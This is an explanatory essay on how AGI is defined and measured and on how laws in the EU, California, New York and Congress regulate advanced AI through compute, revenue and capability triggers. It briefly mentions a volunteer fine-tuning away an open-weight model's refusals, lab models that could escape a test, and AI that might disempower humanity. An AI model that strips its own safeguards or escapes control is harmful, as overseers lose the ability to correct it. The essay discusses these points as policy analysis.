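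Astra's grade would depend heavily on the task. In mathematics, it helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie no more than 186 apart, improving on the previous best of 240. But The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis found a hallucination rate of 51 per cent on a knowledge test, and worse results than its predecessor's on banking support. An overall grade of "Competent" seems defensible, while "Expert" would be hard to justify. The consultancy Forrester gave a similar verdict in the title of its blog post, *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

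*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities drawn from a theory of human intelligence, each worth 10 per cent of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. Long-term memory storage is among the most serious weaknesses of current systems.

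No score for Astra appears to be public, and even a high one might not settle whether it is AGI. A system that was perfect at nine of the ten abilities but couldn't store new memories would score 90 per cent, yet a person who couldn't store new memories would struggle in most jobs. Astra can keep notes during long programming sessions and search its earlier work. If evaluators counted those notes as long-term memory, its score could rise by up to ten points without any change to its weights.

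### Two scores on the same day

ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests for AI, defines AGI as a system that can learn every skill people can learn, and just as efficiently. Its latest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports two launch-day scores for Astra, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

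The difference came from the *harness*, the software around a model that determines what it can use and remember. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes. The other harness, which uses OpenAI's features, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. With this harness, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none", well above its best score on the standard harness.

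OpenAI compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 per cent on that harness, which is still a very large improvement. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown in July how much the harness matters. If the same factor applied to Sol's 7.8 per cent, Sol would score about 23 per cent against Astra's 99.9.

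OpenAI can reasonably defend the higher score. It says the settings better match real use and don't specifically target this test, and any developer who uses its service can switch them on. A person playing one of these games also remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. ARC Prize prefers the standard harness for comparing companies because it treats every model alike, and it thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes. The higher score is more useful for judging what an AI agent might do in the world, since a customer who wants the best results will leave the memory on.

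ARC Prize was impressed that Astra, with the OpenAI features, took fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency. But this measure does not include cost. The 99.9 per cent run cost almost $19,000, while human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

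OpenAI said Astra "saturates" the test, meaning its score leaves almost no room for improvement. ARC Prize replied that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Astra has done extremely well at one kind of learning, but ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers any skill a person can learn.

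The psychologist Gary Marcus had warned against this leap before Astra's release. In *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, he sees "no reason whatsoever" to think the model is AGI. He argues that mathematics and programming are special cases, because a computer can check the answers and generate endless practice problems, which it can't do for a military strategy. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't refute him, since a computer can also check whether a player has won a game. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus complain more broadly about people who mistake high test scores for real-world flexibility.

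After the release, Marcus called Astra "pretty impressive" and was pleased that it built symbolic models of its surroundings, as he had long recommended. The forum user gleem quotes these remarks in *On Progress Toward AGI*. Marcus told Huang that he had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester answers that Marcus keeps changing the standard himself. Marcus helped develop the ten-ability definition, but then switched to ten tasks from a bet he had made in 2024, several of which look to Forrester more like superintelligence. Forrester's complaint is fair if Marcus calls all ten tasks necessary for AGI, but Astra hasn't been shown to meet the easier ten-ability definition either.

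### Forecasts of different things

A forecast of when AGI will arrive depends on how AGI is defined. In July 2026, the forecast dates for the two best-known AGI questions on Metaculus, a website where volunteers make predictions, were four years apart. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts, published a much later date in June.

| Forecast | What an AI would have to do | Middle estimate |
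|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | Pass several set tests, including a school mathematics exam and an old video game | 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | Pass harder tests, including a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it and the assembly of a model car | 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |

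About 1,800 people had answered the first Metaculus question and 1,900 the second, so the four-year gap probably comes more from the wording than from who answered. The 18-year gap between 2032 and 2050 is harder to interpret because the Institute asked different people. It also put the same question to its *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of prediction, and their middle estimate was 2047, only three years earlier than 2050. This suggests that the demanding definition explains a good part of the 18-year gap, though Metaculus users may differ from both groups.

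The 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the experts' median estimate of that chance was 80 per cent. Half of 80 per cent is 40, so their answers imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. The experts answered in April and May, before Astra, and the Institute thinks the typical expert has been underestimating progress. A minister who hears "2028" will plan differently from one who hears "2050", even if the forecasters behind the two dates expect much the same machines.

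### Is the term worth keeping?

OpenAI's use of the term "AGI" gives critics a reason to drop it. Fortune (2025) reported that Sam Altman was backing away from talk of AGI in August 2025, when GPT-5 had disappointed many people. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles he published in April 2026 put less weight on AGI than the charter had. By September, Brockman was welcoming reporters to the AGI era while conceding that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing". A company can emphasise a term this vague when launching a product and play it down when expectations become awkward. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* also gives a second definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which does not mention paid work.

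One alternative is to tie duties to something that people can measure, as laws do when they use the amount of computing power spent on training. In its essay of 30 November, OpenAI suggested basing thresholds on *perplexity*, together with other tests, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. It comes from the same loss that developers reduce during training:

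perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

If a model always gives the correct next token a probability of 0.25, its perplexity is 4. If the probability is 0.5, its perplexity is 2, so lower perplexity means better prediction. OpenAI also wants the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

Labs could compare perplexity only if they all used the same text and allowed for the different ways their models divide it into tokens. Perplexity also doesn't measure everything that makes a system capable. Astra had the same weights, and therefore the same perplexity, when it scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and when it scored 99.9 per cent. A regulator would therefore need the other tests to cover the tools and memory that a developer adds to a model.

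Keeping the term "AGI" also has some practical value. OpenAI's mission is still about AGI, and the public can't judge whether the company is fulfilling it without some idea of what the term means. Separate thresholds for hacking or biology could also miss a system that stays below each one but could replace people in a wide range of jobs. The ten-ability score gives legislators a rough picture of that breadth. Its rise from 27 per cent for GPT-4 to 57 per cent for GPT-5 is easier to follow than dozens of separate results, even if people disagree about whether 100 per cent would be AGI.

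People who use the term "AGI" can also disagree about how to respond to it. The Next Web reported that on the day Huang celebrated AGI and promised more chips, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. Experts who spoke to Information Age questioned whether Astra had begun an AGI era. A rough target like AGI is enough to start this debate while there is still time to prepare, but companies and courts can't use it to determine when a duty begins.

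The term AGI is therefore more useful for reporting progress than for triggering rights or duties. An outside body could publish each new model's scores on a fixed set of abilities, along with the harness it used and human scores on the same tests. A lab would still want to look good, but it would have less reason to dispute a single point if no payment or legal duty depended on it. METR's researchers inside Anthropic would be well placed to do this for the company's unreleased models.

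## What laws regulate in place of AGI

The European Union, California and New York have written laws for advanced AI that apply according to measurable quantities, mainly the computation used to train a model and its developer's revenue, so they don't need a definition of AGI. These thresholds make it much clearer when a duty begins, but a model can be dangerous without reaching any of them. A bill in the US Congress would instead regulate by capability and ban "superintelligence".

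### The triggers and their status

A *compute threshold* is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers.

The EU's AI Act sets special duties for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that a model belongs to this class if evaluations show "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides the model has them. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of models in this class must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

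California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". Its fullest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a safety framework and explain how they follow it. New York's RAISE Act also exempts companies below $500 million, according to *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is a similar transparency measure, and Anthropic supported all three.

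In June Anthropic proposed a federal rule that combines these triggers. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that it would apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test matters because a start-up can raise billions from investors and train a leading model before it sells anything.

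The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. It would also ban systems with a "precursor" trait, meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill sets no compute or revenue threshold for these bans. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) counts six precursor traits in the bill, starting with the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research.

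| Measure | Trigger | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ FLOP (presumption), or high-impact capabilities | In force; the Commission can enforce these duties since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations; fullest duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier models from developers with $500 million in revenue | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
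| Anthropic's federal proposal | Over 10²⁵ FLOP, plus revenue or research spending | Proposal |
| Sanders and Casar bill | Superintelligence or a precursor trait | Introduced in September 2026 |

### What the EU can now do

The EU's duties for these models began in August 2025, but for the first year the Commission couldn't punish developers for ignoring them. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for a company with revenue of €50 billion is €1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

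There appears to be no public record of a fine or recall under these powers. Four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case, so the lack of penalties is weak evidence that companies are complying. The power to withdraw a model resembles what the US Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June, but the Commission has to follow a procedure that companies could read in advance.

### Estimating a model's training computation

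Developers often keep their training computation secret, but outsiders can estimate it with a simple formula:

C = 6ND

*C* is the computation in FLOP, *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. Parameters are mostly the model's weights. Many large models use only some of their weights for any given token, and only those count as active.

To process one token, the network multiplies each active weight by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. The training program then works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight, and each layer's inputs, affected the error. This takes about four more operations per weight, so training takes about six operations per active weight for every token.

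For a model with 49 billion active parameters and an assumed 20 trillion training tokens, the estimate is:

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about 59 per cent of the EU's threshold and 6 per cent of California's. The developer would have to train the same model on about 34 trillion tokens to reach the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP and on about 340 trillion to reach California's 10²⁶. Caputo cites an estimate that only about 300 trillion tokens of text exist, so a model of this size could train on all of it once and stay below California's threshold.

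An inspector can check the number of operations a developer reports for a training run against its hardware. Suppose the developer uses 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and keeps them 40 per cent busy. The chips will perform 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days and 10²⁶ in about 290. The developer would find it hard to hide such a run from someone with access to its electricity bills and cloud contracts, but could more easily misstate the number of training tokens.

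The formula covers training on existing text. Reinforcement learning takes more computation per token because the model first generates its own attempts. Generating them takes about two operations per active weight per token, and training on them takes another six. If the developer in the example did this with 12 trillion tokens, it would add 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and bring the total to 1.06 × 10²⁵, just over the EU's threshold. A model's legal status can therefore depend on whether the law counts computation done after pre-training.

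### Four models that are hard to classify

The table applies each trigger to four kinds of model. High revenue triggers the California and New York laws only if the developer has also trained a frontier model.

| Model | EU: 10²⁵ FLOP | California: 10²⁶ operations | Revenue over $500 million | Sanders and Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model distilled from a large one | Far below, but the Commission can still designate it | Far below | Irrelevant without a frontier model | Covered if it has a banned trait |
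| Model improved mainly after pre-training | Can cross the line, because later training counts | Usually below | Depends on the developer | Covered if it has a banned trait |
| Altered open-weight model with no company behind it | Alteration too small to matter | Alteration too small to matter | None | Covered, including possession |
| Powerful model used only inside a lab | Probably outside the Act | Covered above the line | Met by the largest labs | Covered, including internal use |

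**A small distilled model** can have much of a larger model's skill without having the same legal status. If a developer trains an 8-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens generated by the 49-billion-parameter model, training takes 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The EU also counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data, which adds about 4.9 × 10²³. The total is still only about a fourteenth of the EU's threshold, because the computation that trained the larger model doesn't appear to count towards the smaller model's total.

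The text that New York's legislature first passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. With the chips described above and a hypothetical price of $2 per chip-hour, the computation for this student model would cost about $1 million, so even that text would not cover it. A capability test could catch it, but only if an official knew the model existed and had a reason to test it.

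The training-compute thresholds in the AI Act and SB 53 can cover a model improved mainly after pre-training. The AI Act's recitals, which explain how to read the law, count fine-tuning as well as pre-training, and SB 53 explicitly counts reinforcement learning. Neither threshold counts the computation a model uses while it answers. A customer who lets a model use more computation per answer, or gives it better memory, may get a much more capable system without adding to its training compute.

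**An altered open-weight model** may have no developer that a regulator can find. A volunteer who removes a model's refusals with 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each uses about 3 × 10¹⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP) on the 49-billion-parameter model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on its developer's duties only after using a third as much computation as the original training. For this model, that would be about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly seven million times what the volunteer used.

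The guideline protects ordinary users from duties they couldn't fulfil, since a small firm that adapts a model to Estonian can't assess the model's potential for use in biological attacks. It also leaves nobody responsible for what the volunteer changed, although the company that published the original may have duties for its own version. The Sanders and Casar bill would forbid any person to possess a banned system, so it could apply to the volunteer and everyone who downloaded the modified model, but finding them all would be hard.

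The most important gap in the EU's law may concern **powerful models that stay inside a lab**. The Act's definition leaves out models used for research or prototyping before they go on the market. Such a model can help build its successor, or escape from a test, before it has any customers. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported that in August AI systems were completing 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier.

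The EU's recitals exempt purely internal uses that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others. A model that writes most of a commercial product's code might count as essential, and so might not be exempt. California's SB 53 is weaker than the EU's law in most ways, but it addresses internal use more directly and covers more of it. It requires large developers to assess the risk of a catastrophe from their own use of frontier models and to send the state summaries.

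### Is training computation still a good guide?

Early in 2025, when several labs had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large pre-training runs, Caputo argued that thresholds based on the scale of pre-training might be becoming less effective. Developers seemed to be running short of good training data, and the new reasoning models improved by using more computation when they answered. If progress no longer required enormous training runs, more companies could reach the frontier, and regulators would have to watch many developers while knowing less about what each might produce. He also noted that the AI Act regulates "models", although the danger may come from agents and other systems that developers build around them.

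Events since then support part of his argument. GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 with the same training computation because its harness changed. Open-weight developers have also stayed within months of the leading labs. But OpenAI said Astra came from its biggest training run, so large runs still matter at the frontier. Caputo left this possibility open, and he thinks some form of compute regulation will remain necessary because using a lot of computation still improves models fairly reliably.

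Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the thresholds are only a first filter. A developer can calculate before training whether a model will cross the threshold, but can't test the model's abilities until it is at least partly trained. A threshold also spares thousands of small developers from expensive tests. Regulators can then examine the models above it and decide which are dangerous. The EU's law works roughly this way, since the Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

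Lawmakers can also revise the threshold. The Decoder reports that Anthropic wants officials to review its proposed criteria every year and eventually base them on capability, because dangerous models will probably need less computation over time. S. 2938, a Senate bill on testing advanced AI, initially defines such AI by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. According to Congress Docket, the energy secretary could replace that definition by rule if Congress approved.

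A compute threshold would have to be revised quickly. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given skill to a third each year, a skill that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take 10²⁵ in about two years. A lower threshold would still cover models with that skill, but it would also cover more harmless models as chips became cheaper. No single threshold can include every dangerous model and exclude every harmless one.

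Compute thresholds are therefore a sensible first filter for models that companies build from scratch at great expense. They work badly for distilled and altered models, which a regulator may never examine if it looks only at models above the threshold. Caputo suggests grouping similar models and watching for breakthroughs across a whole field instead of inspecting every developer. He also proposes that cloud companies report when customers use very large amounts of computation to run a model. That could catch someone running a dangerous system at large scale, though cloud companies would have to learn more about what their customers are doing.

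### Deciding whether a model "advances the frontier"

Amodei proposes a waiting period before a new model may help build its successors, and this rule needs a different trigger. Freedom Bunker describes Anthropic's own 14-day wait as applying to any newly trained model that "advances the frontier". The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* refers more broadly to "new frontier models". The difference would matter in a law, since a lab in third place could train a new frontier model that improves its own position without advancing the frontier.

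A regulator would first have to decide which models make up the frontier. If only public models count, a lab might have to wait even though a rival secretly has a better model. If secret models count too, the lab can't know whether its model is ahead, though a regulator with access to every lab could tell it. Comparing each model with the same lab's previous best would avoid this problem, but then labs that are behind would also have to wait.

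The regulator would also need to choose a test, and the two ARC-AGI-3 scores show that a model's harness can determine whether it appears to advance the frontier. The law would need to set a minimum gain, because small differences can be noise. To stop a lab from avoiding the wait through many small gains, the regulator could compare each new model with the last one that went through a waiting period. If the minimum gain were 5 points on some index and each model improved by 2 points on the one before, the third model would be 6 points ahead and would have to wait.

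Anthropic wants the rule but hasn't yet worked out how to write it. In October its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company's draft bill left out some of Amodei's ideas on pacing because they were so new that Anthropic was still working on "if or how they can be converted into policy language" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

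A fixed set of tests with a published margin would be a workable start if an evaluator inside the lab could run them on unreleased models. Critics would still object to the length of the wait. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, said that nothing Amodei proposed would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating" (Common Dreams, 2026).

### Deciding whether a model is superintelligent

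Sanders and Casar, the sponsors of the ban, changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. On 3 September, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, they summarised it as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". When they introduced the bill on 23 September, they described it as AI that "exceeds" people across "most domains", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

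The earlier wording is close to many definitions of AGI. On the day Sanders and Casar published it, OpenAI's president said he believed his company had reached AGI. If he was right, a ban using that wording might have covered a product OpenAI was launching. The later wording requires more capable AI but, like OpenAI's charter, leaves open which people the AI must outperform.

A court would also need a list of domains, and the outcome of the case could depend on how the list divides them. Suppose a model is ahead of people in five of ten domains, including mathematics and programming, so it isn't ahead in most of them. If an official splits mathematics and programming into three domains each, the same model is ahead in nine of fourteen.

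The definition also covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. No one can test for that directly. Evaluators could test for the skills it would require, such as hacking and deception, but they would have to judge how those skills combine. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that nobody yet knows how to reliably determine a model's future dangers. They were criticizing Amodei's plan to judge models case by case, but the same problem makes a capability-based ban hard to apply.

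The precursor traits are meant to solve this by letting the authorities act before superintelligence exists. That makes sense for an irreversible danger. But the sponsors have said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", and Reason points out that, if so, the bill would already outlaw models the leading labs use. METR estimated that the pace of improvement at Anthropic had doubled, and prosecutors and companies could argue for years about whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research.

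Reason, a libertarian magazine, generally dislikes regulation, and the sponsors might not mind if their bill stopped some current work. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* presents the bill as a way to hold the labs to earlier promises, quoting OpenAI's pledge to "halt further development" and similar ones from Meta and Anthropic. Still, the penalties make vague wording more serious. Misreading SB 53 may lead a company to publish a report it didn't have to, but a researcher who misreads the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and the bill punishes recklessness as well as intent.

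According to the text on Congress.wiki, S. 2938 would create a testing programme to help Congress determine whether AI systems could reach superintelligence or escape human control. The programme would also develop options for oversight, including nationalisation. Because the bill treats superintelligence as a subject for research, the term's vagueness does less harm than it would in a criminal offence.

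President Trump added to the confusion in September by telling his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, because he thought the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. If officials follow this instruction, "super intelligence" may include ordinary software such as spam filters in one document, while in another it is described as a threat to humanity.

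### Whom the laws can't reach

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in Europe, wherever the company is based, so a Chinese developer that publishes weights there may have duties under it. But the Commission will struggle to collect a fine if the company has no staff, customers or money in Europe. An order to withdraw the model won't delete existing copies. The Act also excludes systems that governments use only for military or national security purposes.

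The revenue threshold in California's and New York's laws exempts well-funded start-ups with few sales, as well as universities and volunteers. Frazier adds that start-ups dispute whether the exemption spares them the cost of compliance. Congress can also override both states' laws, and Anthropic's leaked draft would have overridden parts of them. None of these thresholds would deter a criminal who uses a stolen model or one that a hobbyist altered at home.

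As written, the Sanders and Casar bill has the widest reach, since it would forbid any "person" from developing, funding or possessing a banned system. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, and it had not become law by the end of November. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thinks some Republicans might support. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a bill in Britain also seeks a ban.

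Even if both bills passed, they couldn't stop a lab in China. The bill from Sanders and Casar would therefore make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls to keep others from building it. The day before they introduced the bill, Trump told the UN General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence."
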